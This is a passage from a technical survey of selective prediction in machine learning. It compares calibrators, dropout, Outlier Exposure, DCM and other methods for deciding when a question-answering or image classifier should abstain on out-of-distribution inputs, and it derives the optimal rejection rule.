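The type of calibrator also matters. If the longest SQuAD passage in the training set has 600 words, a random forest treats a 2,000-word article like a 600-word passage, because none of its tests separate the two lengths. Known out-of-distribution data with longer passages let the trees add tests in that range.

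The remaining features mattered less. Removing the model's top probability lowered coverage by only 0.6 points, because the next four probabilities contain much of the same information. Removing those four lowered it by 1.8 points, and removing the answer's length lowered it by 0.4. Without any of the five probabilities, coverage fell to 24.6%, so passage length is useful only in combination with the model's confidence.

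Other features made the result slightly worse. Kamath added the length of the question, which lowered coverage from 56.1% to 55.9%, and then the number of words shared by question and passage, which lowered it to 55.5%. The proposed explanation is that question length affects difficulty differently across datasets. A long SQuAD question gives the model more words to match with the passage, whereas a long HotpotQA question may join two conditions that the model can't handle together. The drops are too small to prove this, but they illustrate a risk for any learned rejector, which is that a feature associated with correct answers in one dataset can be associated with errors in another.

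### Dropout, outliers and unanswerable questions

Running the main model 30 times with dropout and averaging the probabilities worked better than the calibrator without dropout features. It raised the coverage of softmax response at 80% accuracy from 48.2% to 57.5%, without a calibrator or any known data. Giving the calibrator these averaged probabilities and their variance raised its coverage to 58.4% when it was trained only on SQuAD and 60.0% when it was also trained on known data. The known data added 1.6 points with these features, compared with 2.4 without them.

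Dropout also nearly removed the calibrator's lead over retraining at 80% accuracy, where the retrained main model with dropout had a coverage of 59.6% and the calibrator had 60.0%. At 90% accuracy, the calibrator was still ahead by 35.0% to 30.4%. Dropout requires 30 times as much computation per question. It also requires access to the inside of the model, which a developer who uses someone else's model through an online service may not have.

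Kamath and colleagues also trained the same random forest, with the same features and examples, to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. At 80% accuracy, this outlier detector covered only 37.9% of questions, 10 points less than softmax response. Even a perfect detector would have covered only about 51%, less than the source-only calibrator. The main model was right on 81% of the SQuAD questions, so a detector that accepted all of them could add only a few out-of-distribution questions before accuracy fell to 80%.

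Training on unanswerable questions did not substitute for training on out-of-distribution ones. Kamath and colleagues trained a main model on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and fitted a new calibrator to it. The area under the risk-coverage curve was 18.38, almost the same as the original system's 18.47. Training the calibrator on out-of-distribution questions also didn't teach it to recognise unanswerable ones. It scored 54.0% on SQuAD 2.0, barely better than softmax response at 53.1%. Unanswerable questions look like ordinary SQuAD questions, so passage length and similar clues don't distinguish them.

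The final control varied the share of SQuAD questions in both the calibrator's training data and the test. The calibrator's advantage over softmax response was largest for mixtures and close to zero when the questions were all from SQuAD or all out-of-distribution. In the all-out-of-distribution case, a calibrator trained on one dataset was hardly better than softmax response at ranking questions from another. The benefit that transferred between datasets was mostly a correction for the difference between SQuAD and out-of-distribution questions, rather than a better prediction of which out-of-distribution questions the model would get right.

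Because both shares changed together, the calibrator also always trained on the same proportion of foreign examples as it met in testing. Real users may send 5% foreign questions one month and 40% the next, and a calibrator trained on an even mixture could then abstain too often or too rarely.

### Which datasets helped which

The calibrator beat softmax response in all twenty pairs, and by more when the known and unknown datasets were similar. Training it on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web snippets, improved results on the other. Training it on NewsQA, the only other dataset without Wikipedia passages, improved results on both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, and Kamath and colleagues attribute this to its questions that combine several facts.

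These comparisons are with softmax response, not with the source-only calibrator. Since the source-only calibrator already had most of the average gain, the known out-of-distribution data could have had no effect in some pairs, or even hurt, and the calibrator trained with it could still have beaten softmax response.

The retrained main models show a similar pattern. The table gives their percentage accuracy when they answer every question. Each row names the dataset that supplied the 2,000 known examples, and brackets mark results on that same dataset.

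| Training data | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | NewsQA | Natural Questions | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 48.4 | 44.9 | 40.5 | 42.8 | 18.0 |
| + TriviaQA | (50.5) | 44.0 | 39.2 | 47.1 | 25.2 |
| + HotpotQA | 49.4 | (53.6) | 39.9 | 48.2 | 24.4 |
| + NewsQA | 50.2 | 42.9 | (44.0) | 47.1 | 20.4 |
| + Natural Questions | 51.4 | 44.4 | 40.9 | (54.9) | 26.0 |
| + SearchQA | 56.6 | 44.3 | 40.2 | 47.1 | (59.8) |

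Retraining on examples from one foreign dataset raised accuracy on another by an average of 2.5 points across all twenty pairs. SearchQA examples raised accuracy on TriviaQA by 8 points, but only HotpotQA's own examples raised accuracy on HotpotQA. Kamath and colleagues conclude that retraining generally doesn't improve accuracy on other foreign datasets. That is true for HotpotQA and NewsQA, but accuracy on the other three rose in every case. The retrained model's better coverage may therefore come partly from making fewer mistakes, not only from ranking its answers better.

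Some of the calibrator's apparent overconfidence came from the scoring. With NewsQA as the known dataset and TriviaQA as the unknown one, Kamath and colleagues sampled 100 of the main model's answers that were marked wrong but had received high confidence from the calibrator. Of these, 62 were acceptable but didn't match the expected wording. With HotpotQA as the unknown dataset, the figure was 34.

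They also sampled 100 correct answers that the calibrator had refused from each dataset. On TriviaQA, 45 depended on linking words to something mentioned much earlier in the passage or in its title, which training on SQuAD and NewsQA had not prepared the calibrator for. In another 25, the passage didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. On HotpotQA, 65 of the refused answers were the only plausible candidates in their passages. For example, a question about a length is easy to answer if the passage gives only one length. The model may have guessed correctly in such cases, so the calibrator's low confidence was reasonable even though it counted as an error.

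### When the developer has examples from the test distribution

Retraining the main model works better than training a calibrator, however, if the developer has examples from the distribution that will appear in the test. Adding them to the main model's training data and using softmax response gave an area of 16.35, compared with 17.87 when they were used to train the calibrator. Retraining can correct wrong answers that a calibrator could only refuse. As the accuracies in brackets above show, adding 2,000 examples from a dataset raised the main model's accuracy on that dataset by about 14 points on average, and from 18% to 60% on SearchQA.

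The same figures show roughly how much training on one foreign dataset helps with another. The calibrator trained only on SQuAD had an area of 19.27. Including examples from the test distribution reduced this by 1.40, and including examples from a different foreign dataset instead reduced it by 0.80, a little over half as much on average. Both reductions were small compared with the gap to the best possible ranking, which had an area of 9.64.

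The choice between a calibrator and retraining also depends on how predictable the out-of-distribution inputs are. Kamath and colleagues found that when the test came from a different out-of-distribution dataset than the known examples, training a calibrator on those examples worked better than retraining the model on them, however many there were. The calibrator is also much quicker to refit than BERT and needs only the model's outputs.

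### Features that describe the question

Kamath and colleagues' seven features contain almost no information about a question's content. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, gave the calibrator a summary of the text. The main model turns each word of the question and passage into a list of 768 numbers, and the summary is the average of these lists. The calibrator might then learn, for example, that the main model does badly on questions about rare names.

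They fitted calibrators to SQuAD and one known dataset, then tested them on the four remaining datasets with no SQuAD questions mixed in. Like Kamath and colleagues, they built the calibrators from decision trees. The table gives coverage at 80% accuracy. The last row adds a summary of a passage paraphrased by translating it into another language and back.

| Features | Known data: HotpotQA | Known data: Natural Questions |
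|---|---|---|
| Softmax response, no calibrator | 38.3% | 45.9% |
| Kamath and colleagues' features, including dropout | 39.7% | 51.5% |
| Summary of the text only | 41.6% | 54.3% |
| Both | 42.7% | 56.5% |
| Both, and the paraphrased passage | 43.9% | 57.6% |

With Natural Questions as the known data, adding the text summary to the earlier features raised coverage by 5.0 points on datasets the calibrator had never seen, close to the 5.7-point gain on new questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions. This is encouraging, because a calibrator with 768 extra features could easily have learned quirks of its training datasets.

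The original features helped even without SQuAD questions in the test, whereas Kamath and colleagues' calibrator had almost no advantage on purely foreign questions. One likely reason is that the four foreign datasets form a mixture, and the same score can mean different things in different datasets. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because changing the known dataset also changes the four test datasets. Every calibrator in the table learned from foreign examples, so the results don't show how much those examples contributed.

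Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested Kamath and colleagues' features, without dropout, in a setting that is easier for the calibrator because they fitted it to 500 examples from the same out-of-distribution dataset as the test. They measured the area under a curve of answer quality against coverage, so higher is better.

The calibrator scored 76.6 on TriviaQA, against 76.7 for softmax response, and 76.8 on HotpotQA, against 75.7. These tests each used a single dataset, and the small differences fit with Kamath and colleagues' finding that the calibrator needs a mixture to be useful. The difference was larger on a version of SQuAD in which every passage ends with a misleading sentence, where the calibrator raised the area from 70.9 to 76.8. Softmax response barely ranked those answers, with a quality score of 72.4 at 25% coverage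 and 70.4 at 75% coverage.

Ye and Durrett then added features that describe how the main model reached its answer. They hid different words in the input, estimated how much each word affected the output, and added up the effects by type of word. For instance, an answer to a question about a named person is suspect if the name had little effect on it. The new features raised the area to 83.9 on the misleading passages, 78.7 on TriviaQA and 78.2 on HotpotQA. Like dropout, the method has the drawback of requiring extra computation, because it runs the main model on many altered copies of each question.

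### Tests across tasks

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared several confidence scores on 17 datasets and concluded that none of them consistently and considerably outperforms softmax response. Their random-forest calibrator used features similar to Kamath and colleagues' but was trained only on held-out source data. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100, for softmax response and then for the calibrator. In SNLI, MNLI and DNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP and MRPC, the task is to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. The adversarial tests contain examples designed to mislead a model.

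| Source dataset | Source test | Foreign tests | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 6.71 / 6.15 | 46.73 / 45.93 | 33.69 / 33.27 |
| SNLI | 2.78 / 2.57 | 23.34 / 22.47 | 32.40 / 33.00 |
| MNLI | 5.47 / 5.16 | 16.48 / 14.16 | 28.39 / 29.57 |
| DNLI | 7.36 / 3.88 | 53.59 / 52.35 | 51.85 / 52.91 |
| QQP | 2.00 / 2.04 | 31.72 / 31.09 | 60.90 / 61.22 |
| MRPC | 6.13 / 6.17 | 40.46 / 39.82 | 63.88 / 64.99 |

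The calibrator was a little better than softmax response on the foreign tests for all six source datasets, but worse on the adversarial tests for five of them. These results don't contradict those of Kamath and colleagues. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators without known out-of-distribution data. They also computed the area for each dataset separately and then averaged the results, so they didn't test the mixtures in which a calibrator can help most.

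A calibrator can learn a pattern that holds only in its source data, as DNLI shows. On DNLI, the main model was right 94% and 91% of the time when it predicted the first two labels, but only 76% of the time when it predicted neutral. The calibrator could see the predicted label, and it cut the area on DNLI almost in half. It reduced the area by only 2% on the foreign datasets and increased it on the adversarial ones.

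Varshney and colleagues also trained a second BERT model as a calibrator that read the entire input. On the out-of-distribution question-answering datasets, its area was 60.31, far worse than softmax response's 46.73, and it also did badly on SQuAD. They suspect that the text of correctly and incorrectly answered examples doesn't differ enough for a calibrator to learn from. But Zhang and colleagues' text summaries improved their calibrator, so the problem may be training a whole language model on a limited number of right-or-wrong labels.

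### More detailed labels instead of foreign examples

In *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems*, the same three researchers, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2020), tried to get more out of the source data by replacing the calibrator's right-or-wrong labels with scores that also reflect how difficult each held-out example is. After every epoch of the main model's training, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They defined an example's difficulty as 1 − s, where s is the average of these probabilities, so examples that the model gets right early and keeps getting right have low difficulty.

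If p is the model's softmax response, the calibrator's target for each held-out example is

0.5 + max(s, p)/2 if the answer is right

0.5 − min(s, p)/2 if the answer is wrong

A right answer with p = 0.9 and s = 0.7 has a target of 0.95, and a wrong answer with p = 0.7 and s = 0.2 has a target of 0.40. Right answers therefore never rank below wrong ones. Oddly, though, a wrong answer's target rises with the example's difficulty. If s were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the example would be harder and its target would be 0.475. The developer needs the difficulty only to fit the calibrator, so the system doesn't have to compute it for new inputs.

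The table shows the reduction in area relative to softmax response, as a percentage of the largest possible reduction. A minus sign means the area increased.

| Source dataset → test | Right-or-wrong marks | Difficulty-based targets |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI | 9.0% | 15.8% |
| SNLI → MNLI | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| SNLI → deliberately distorted examples | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| MRPC → MRPC | −0.8% | 6.2% |
| MRPC → QQP | 2.0% | 13.9% |

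The new calibrator did better in every test, including those on out-of-distribution data, even though it was trained without any such data. But it also had extra features, such as the number of words the two sentences share and whether they contain a negation. Varshney and colleagues found that combining difficulty with confidence gave better targets than either alone, so the targets account for some of the improvement, but the table doesn't separate their effect from that of the features.

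It is still common to fit a calibrator to one dataset and hope it works on the next, since this requires no guess about what users will send. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits a logistic calibrator on TriviaQA and uses it to rank answers to Natural Questions without refitting. The paper contrasts this with Kamath and colleagues' use of known out-of-distribution examples, and notes that its calibrator has no finite-sample guarantee on error rates once the dataset changes.

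## Choosing or making the out-of-distribution training data

Kamath and colleagues had five foreign datasets to choose from, and their calibrator gained more when the foreign dataset used to train it resembled the one used to test it. A developer without suitable datasets can collect outliers (foreign inputs) from other sources, save unlabelled inputs from deployment, alter source examples, or pay people to label a few examples from the target distribution, the one the system will face in use. Each option requires different knowledge of the target distribution.

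| Training material | What the developer must know about the test inputs | What the rejector can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Collected outliers | Roughly how varied they will be | How the collected outliers differ from source data |
| Unlabelled deployment data | A sample of them, but not which are foreign | What the incoming mixture looks like |
| Artificial perturbations | Which kinds of change are likely | Where the model becomes unreliable as inputs change |
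| Labelled target examples | The inputs themselves and a few correct answers | Which target inputs the model gets wrong |

### A cue that marks only the known outliers

Training a rejector on out-of-distribution data can make it worse on other out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose a classifier names the animals in ordinary photographs. The developer fits a calibrator to 1,000 held-out photographs and 1,000 scanned drawings of animals, and every drawing has a white margin. The calibrator has two features: whether the classifier's softmax response is high or low, and whether the image has a margin.

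| Images | Softmax response | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no margin | High | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Photographs, no margin | Low | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Drawings, margin | High | 600 | 150 | 25% |
| Drawings, margin | Low | 400 | 40 | 10% |

With a threshold of 80%, the system answers only when the softmax response is high and there is no margin. It is right 95% of the time on new photographs and drawings of the same kind.

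Users then send infrared pictures from trail cameras instead of drawings. Suppose the classifier is exactly as confident and as accurate on these as on the drawings, but the infrared pictures have no margins. Given 1,000 photographs and 1,000 infrared pictures, the system answers 1,500 and gets 1,005 right, or 67%. The calibrator still gives each of the 1,500 answers a 95% chance of being right.

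A calibrator without the margin feature would have avoided this. Its fitting data would include 1,500 images with a high softmax response, and the classifier got 1,005 of them right. The calibrator would therefore estimate 67% accuracy for such images, which is also correct for the new mixture, and refuse them all.

More varied outliers would also have helped. If half of the drawings had lacked margins, accuracy in the fitting data on high-confidence images without margins would have been 77.5%, below the threshold. But a test on drawings with margins can't reveal the problem, however many drawings it includes.

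### Outlier Exposure and its uniform target

Outlier Exposure trains the classifier itself to be unsure about collected outliers. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, attribute it to Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018). The developer takes a trained classifier with K classes and continues training it with the loss

L = (average of −log p_y over source examples) + λ · (average of −(1/K) Σ log pₖ over outliers)

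The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 0.9 for one class, with the remaining 0.1 split equally among the other nine, contributes 4.06 to the second average, while an outlier that gets 0.1 for every class contributes 2.30. After training, the developer can use softmax response as usual, because foreign inputs should have low scores.

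In the example above, the classifier named the animal correctly in 190 of the 1,000 drawings. A calibrator learns from those 190 as right answers, while Outlier Exposure lowers confidence on all 1,000. Lowering confidence suits a photograph of a car, but it also teaches the system to refuse drawings of animals that it would have named correctly. Outlier Exposure doesn't need labels for its outliers, however, so the developer can use a very large collection.

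### Unlabelled data from deployment

Choi and colleagues' own method, Data-Driven Confidence Minimization (DCM), uses the same form of loss, usually with λ = 0.5, but different outliers. It lowers confidence on data they call the uncertainty set. Their analysis says that this set should contain foreign examples similar to those in the test, and that if it does, the developer doesn't need to remove source examples from it when the aim is to detect outliers.

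The second condition is surprising, because the loss then lowers confidence on familiar images too. But those images resemble training examples, for which cross-entropy pulls the other way. If an image appears in both sets and has true class probabilities p, the total loss is lowest when the network predicts

(p + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the correct class of an unambiguously labelled image gets a probability of 0.70. A foreign image appears only in the uncertainty set, so its only target is the uniform distribution and each class gets 0.10. A threshold between 0.10 and 0.70 separates the two kinds of image.

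The proof assumes that every source example in the uncertainty set is also in the training data, that no foreign example is, and that confidence changes smoothly between nearby inputs. If confidence can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, a confidence gap of 0.60 guarantees the right order only for inputs within 0.03 of those examples. The guarantee does not cover unknown outliers farther away.

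For the main outlier tests, Choi and colleagues built an uncertainty set from 5,000 source images and 1,000 foreign images, all unlabelled. The test set contained different images from the same two datasets in the same proportions. The table gives the percentage of source images that each system refused when its threshold was set to refuse 95% of the foreign images, so lower is better. The first two rows are averages over four foreign datasets: SVHN and three sets of photographs of objects and scenes.

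| Source data | Foreign data | Softmax response | Outlier Exposure | DCM with softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Four datasets | 30.9 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Four datasets | 72.1 | 59.4 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 45.7 | 28.3 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 58.0 |

Outlier Exposure's results are more informative about unknown outliers. Its training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its creators have since withdrawn because some category names were derogatory. The test images came from other datasets, which guards against narrow false cues, although such a large training collection may well contain similar pictures. Training on these outliers carried over well when the source data were CIFAR-10 and much less well when they were CIFAR-100. The comparison with the softmax networks isn't perfectly controlled, because they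 trained on 40,000 source images and the Outlier Exposure networks trained on all 50,000.

DCM's best version replaced softmax response with an energy score, which combines all the network's raw outputs. It refused only 0.3% and 1.3% of source images in the first two rows. Choi and colleagues report reductions of 6.3% and 58.1% compared with Outlier Exposure, but these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are about 95% and 98%.

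Most of this advantage probably comes from the data, since DCM had trained on images from the same dataset as the test outliers. If those images shared a false cue, it would have worked in the test too. The results show that it helps to have a sample of the inputs the model will face, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of outliers.

Even a sample of the right outliers wasn't always enough. With CIFAR-10 as the source and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, DCM rejected twice as many source images as Outlier Exposure, and also more than plain softmax response. The two datasets have different but similar classes, so there may be no easy cue that separates their images.

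Choi and colleagues found the same difficulty when they trained a network on 50 of CIFAR-100's classes and treated the other 50 as out-of-distribution. DCM rejected 67.3% of source images, and softmax response rejected 68.8%. A learned selector, which was a separate network trained to tell the labelled source images from the unlabelled mixture, did much worse, rejecting 89.0%.

DCM also made the classifier slightly less accurate, with 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 compared with 73.9% for the ordinary network. The developer can avoid this loss by using the ordinary network for the answers and the DCM network only to decide which inputs to refuse.

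### Held-out errors in place of outliers

For selective classification, Choi and colleagues built the uncertainty set from the trained classifier's mistakes on labelled held-out images, without using foreign data. They added the images it got right to the training data, then trained the classifier further with the same loss. Here the uniform target doesn't penalise correct answers, because the uncertainty set contains only images the classifier got wrong. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with about 94.8% accuracy would have supplied roughly 260 mistakes from 5,000 held-out images.

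The tests used four kinds of shift that were absent from training. CIFAR-10-C contains corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, with one hospital reserved for the test. FMoW contains satellite images, with later years in the test. In Waterbirds, about 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, while in the test each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

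The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage on the shifted images alone, as a percentage. Higher is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | Waterbirds | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 70.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 74.5 |
| Calibrator | 72.8 | 94.0 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| Deep Gamblers | 74.3 | 94.8 | 84.8 | 69.2 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 75.3 | 95.1 | 80.3 | 74.1 |
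| Ordinary training on the held-out images | 75.4 | 94.7 | 84.2 | 76.2 |
| DCM | 77.5 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 76.4 |

The fairest comparison for DCM is ordinary further training on the held-out images, because it uses the same images and labels. DCM did better on all four shifts, but the difference was clear only on CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17. On unshifted CIFAR-10 and Camelyon17 images, ordinary further training was slightly better.

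DCM also produced a more accurate classifier. On the Camelyon17 test hospital, its accuracy at full coverage was 78.7%, compared with 72.8% after ordinary further training and 63.1% for the original classifier. Rabanser and Papernot's limit, the area a classifier would reach at its accuracy with perfect ranking, helps to separate accuracy from ranking. The limit is about 97.6 for DCM, 95.9 after ordinary further training and 92.2 for the original classifier. DCM fell short of its limit by about 6 points, and the other two by about 12 and 10. DCM therefore seems to have improved both accuracy and ranking, though the results for the other two classifiers varied a great deal between runs.

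The calibrator in this comparison was weaker than the one that Kamath and colleagues recommend. It followed their general approach, but its only inputs were the classifier's probabilities, and it was trained without known out-of-distribution data. Choi and colleagues also fitted it partly to the classifier's own training images, on which the classifier makes fewer and less representative mistakes. Its poor results therefore don't show that DCM beats a calibrator trained with out-of-distribution examples.

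This split guards against false cues much better than the one in the outlier tests, because DCM never trained on the shifted images and Choi and colleagues tuned its settings on source data. Waterbirds is the most direct test, since the background is itself a false cue for the classifier, and DCM was only 0.3 points better there than ordinary further training. DCM had no foreign examples in any of these tests, so they can't show whether training on one shift helps with another.

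### Simulated shifts and calibrated answers

Developers can use artificial perturbations to train on many kinds of shift without collecting out-of-distribution data. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) used them to train a selector for an already trained classifier. They wanted the accepted answers to be well calibrated, an aim Zollo and colleagues later shared. The selector can therefore accept an uncertain answer if the classifier's confidence in it is reliable.

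Let rᵢ be the classifier's confidence on example i, yᵢ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise, and gᵢ be the selection value, between 0 and 1. The selector minimises

√[(λ₁/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − rᵢ)² (yⱼ − rⱼ)² gᵢgⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ)] − (λ₂/n) Σᵢ log gᵢ

The kernel k is largest when two confidences are equal and shrinks as they move apart. The first term is therefore large when the selector accepts many examples with similar, misleading confidences. The second term stops the selector from refusing every example, because −log g grows without limit as g approaches zero.

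The first term is only an upper bound on the calibration error that Fisch and colleagues wanted to reduce. Perfectly calibrated answers with a confidence of 0.7 have an average squared error of 0.21, while overconfident answers with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 85% have one of only 0.14. The loss can therefore favour the overconfident answers.

For photographs, the perturbations came from AugMix, which chains random operations such as rotating and shearing an image. At each training step, Fisch and colleagues drew 32 perturbations, applied each to its own batch of 1,024 images, and updated the selector on the four batches whose accepted answers were worst calibrated. They trained the CIFAR-10 selector on images kept out of the classifier's training, but reused the classifier's training images for the ImageNet selector.

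For a model that predicts lung cancer from scans, researchers simulated a different mix of patients and equipment by changing how often scans from each of 33 hospitals appeared, without altering the scans themselves.

The selector received the classifier's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input was, such as its distance from the nearest training examples. This should limit false cues, because the selector can use a white margin, for example, only if the margin changes one of these measures.

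Fisch and colleagues tested the photograph selectors on versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet corrupted with noise, blur, weather effects and other damage. They state that none of these corruptions occurred in training. However, they list contrast among the AugMix operations, and Choi and colleagues list it among the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, so at least one kind of change may have appeared in both training and testing. The lung test used 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital and included patients who had received any type of chest scan, whereas the training scans all came from low-dose screening programmes.

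Across these tasks, the learned selector reduced the area under the curve of calibration error against coverage by 18% to 25% relative to typical baselines such as selection by confidence. Selecting the least unusual inputs sometimes made calibration worse than answering everything, so the learned selector did more than reject outliers. On CIFAR-10-C, a selector trained without perturbations reduced the error moderately, and training with perturbations reduced it significantly further. This is direct evidence that training on simulated shifts can help with other shifts, at least for calibration.

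In the lung test, selecting by confidence mostly kept patients with a low predicted risk and rejected a disproportionate number of those who later developed cancer. The learned selector rejected relatively fewer of them, though this may not lower the error rate.

Fisch and colleagues set the threshold for each coverage level on the unlabelled test inputs, so only the selector's ranking had to work on an unseen shift. The developer must also design suitable perturbations for each task. Rotating images, for example, does not help with a shift in text.

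### A penalty for accepting unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also discourage the system from answering in regions of the input space that lack training data. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* trains a model that either abstains or returns a set of possible answers, meant to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. It trains the selection function together with the predictor, as SelectiveNet does, and adds a loss term that lets the predictor keep learning from examples the model refuses.

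The training loss also has a penalty for accepting any point in the whole space of possible inputs, whether or not training examples occur there. Let p(x) be the density of source data at x, L(x) the expected loss from answering, δ the cost of abstaining and λ the weight of the penalty. Answering then contributes p(x)L(x) + λ to the total, and abstaining contributes p(x)δ. The model should answer only if

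L(x) < δ − λ/p(x)

With δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the model accepts an expected loss of up to 0.49 where the density is 1, but only up to 0.30 where it is 0.05. At densities of 0.02 or below, it always abstains. This rule can accept a rather unusual input if it is easy enough, while an outlier detector applies one density limit regardless of difficulty.

The result holds for a model that can represent any function and has unlimited data. In practice, training estimates the penalty from points drawn uniformly at random from the input space. For images, nearly all such points look like television static. A network could keep the estimated penalty low by refusing static and accepting every natural picture, including unfamiliar ones. It would then be relying on static as a cue, just as a network could rely on the white margins of the drawings. The paper reports networks that abstain more on unfamiliar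 images in a digit-recognition task, but a test can reveal reliance on static only if the unfamiliar images include natural pictures.

### Buying labels from the target distribution

The most direct approach is to have people label some of the inputs that the system must answer. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) call this active selective prediction in *ASPEST*. The developer has a classifier trained on source data and the full set of unlabelled test inputs, and can have a limited number of those inputs labelled. The method chooses which inputs to label, in one round or several, and updates both the classifier and its confidence score.

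The choice of which inputs to label affects both the classifier's accuracy and its overconfidence. Chen and colleagues found that labelling the inputs the classifier was least certain about made it fairly accurate, but left it overconfident in some of its mistakes. Labelling a diverse selection avoided the overconfidence but gave lower accuracy. Their method, ASPEST, combines the outputs of copies of the model saved at different points in training, then uses the combined predictions as labels for further training to get more out of a small number of labelled inputs.

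In one test, a classifier trained on MNIST's handwritten digits had to read the house numbers in SVHN. With 100 labels, ASPEST raised the area under the accuracy-coverage curve from 79.36% to 88.84%. Chen and colleagues excluded the labelled inputs from both accuracy and coverage, so the system couldn't improve its score by repeating labels that people had supplied. Some of the gain may come from a better classifier, not only from better ranking.

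The labelled inputs and the remaining test inputs come from the same collection, so a cue learned from the labelled inputs will usually work on the test inputs and raise the score, even if the cue is found only in SVHN. The test also does not show how the updated system would do on a third set of digits, for which the developer would have to buy more labels.

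## The best rejection rule when inputs can be hard or foreign

Training data can only help a rejector that estimates the right quantity. Suppose a digit classifier receives a mixture of digits, some barely legible, and photographs that contain no digit. It should refuse the photographs and the digits it would probably misread. Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, named this problem selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data (SCOD). The best rejection rule has an exact formula, which adds an error score to a weighted outlier score. The weight depends on how common foreign inputs are and how harmful it is to accept them.

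### Deriving the rule

Let π be the share of incoming inputs that are foreign. For an input x, let r(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong if x comes from the source distribution. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of source and foreign inputs, which measure how often each distribution produces inputs like x. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer to a source input, L for any answer to a foreign input, t for refusing a source input, and 0 for refusing a foreign input.

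Each decision adds the following to the expected cost:

answering: (1 − π) · p_in(x) · r(x) + π · p_out(x) · L

abstaining: (1 − π) · p_in(x) · t

The system should answer when answering costs no more than abstaining. Dividing both sides by (1 − π) · p_in(x) gives

r(x) + w · p_out(x)/p_in(x) ≤ t, where w = πL/(1 − π)

*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) gives the rule in this form, and *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent one. Where source inputs never occur, p_in(x) is zero and the system should always refuse. If foreign inputs never occur, w is zero and the formula becomes Chow's rule. If errors on source inputs carry no penalty, r(x) drops out, leaving a pure outlier detector.

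In practice, a person may have to look at every refused input, foreign or not. If refusing a foreign input also has a loss of t, L − t replaces L in the weight and nothing else changes. With L = 1, the formula is then Chow's rule for the whole mixture, with every answer to a foreign input counted as an error.

### Three inputs

Suppose w = 1 and t = 0.2. The weight w is 1 if half of the inputs are foreign and answering one is as bad as any other mistake, or if 10% are foreign and answering one is nine times as bad.

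| Input | Error probability r | Density ratio p_out/p_in | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | answer |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | refuse |
| C | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | refuse |

An error score can't separate A from B, because the classifier is equally likely to be right on both if they are source inputs. An outlier score separates A from B, but C has the lowest outlier score of the three, so any threshold that accepts A also accepts C. A threshold of 0.2 on each score would handle all three inputs correctly, but it would also accept an input with 0.15 on both scores, whose sum is 0.30.

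The right decision also depends on the share of inputs that are foreign. If that share falls from 50% to 10% and L stays at 1, w falls to 0.11. The sum for B is then 0.11, so the system should answer B.

### Foreign inputs with high confidence

Softmax response can even rank foreign inputs in the wrong order. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) analyse this for open-set classification, where the foreign inputs belong to a class missing from the training data. Their paper, *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, is an earlier version of the 2024 paper.

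Suppose a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given images that may show foxes. One blurred image has a 50% chance of showing a cat, 40% a dog and 10% a fox. The classifier has no fox class, so even an ideal one rescales the cat and dog probabilities to sum to 100% and reports 56% for cat. Another image has a 9% chance of showing a cat, 1% a dog and 90% a fox. The classifier reports 90% for cat. Softmax response therefore ranks the second image above the first for acceptance, although the second very likely shows a fox.

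Narasimhan and colleagues prove that if the only aim is to reject the unseen class, the best rule refuses an input when its softmax response is *above* a threshold. This threshold varies by input and depends on the true probabilities of all the classes, including the unseen one. The result therefore shows that no fixed threshold on softmax response is reliable, not that high confidence is generally a bad sign.

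### When a foreign input has a correct answer

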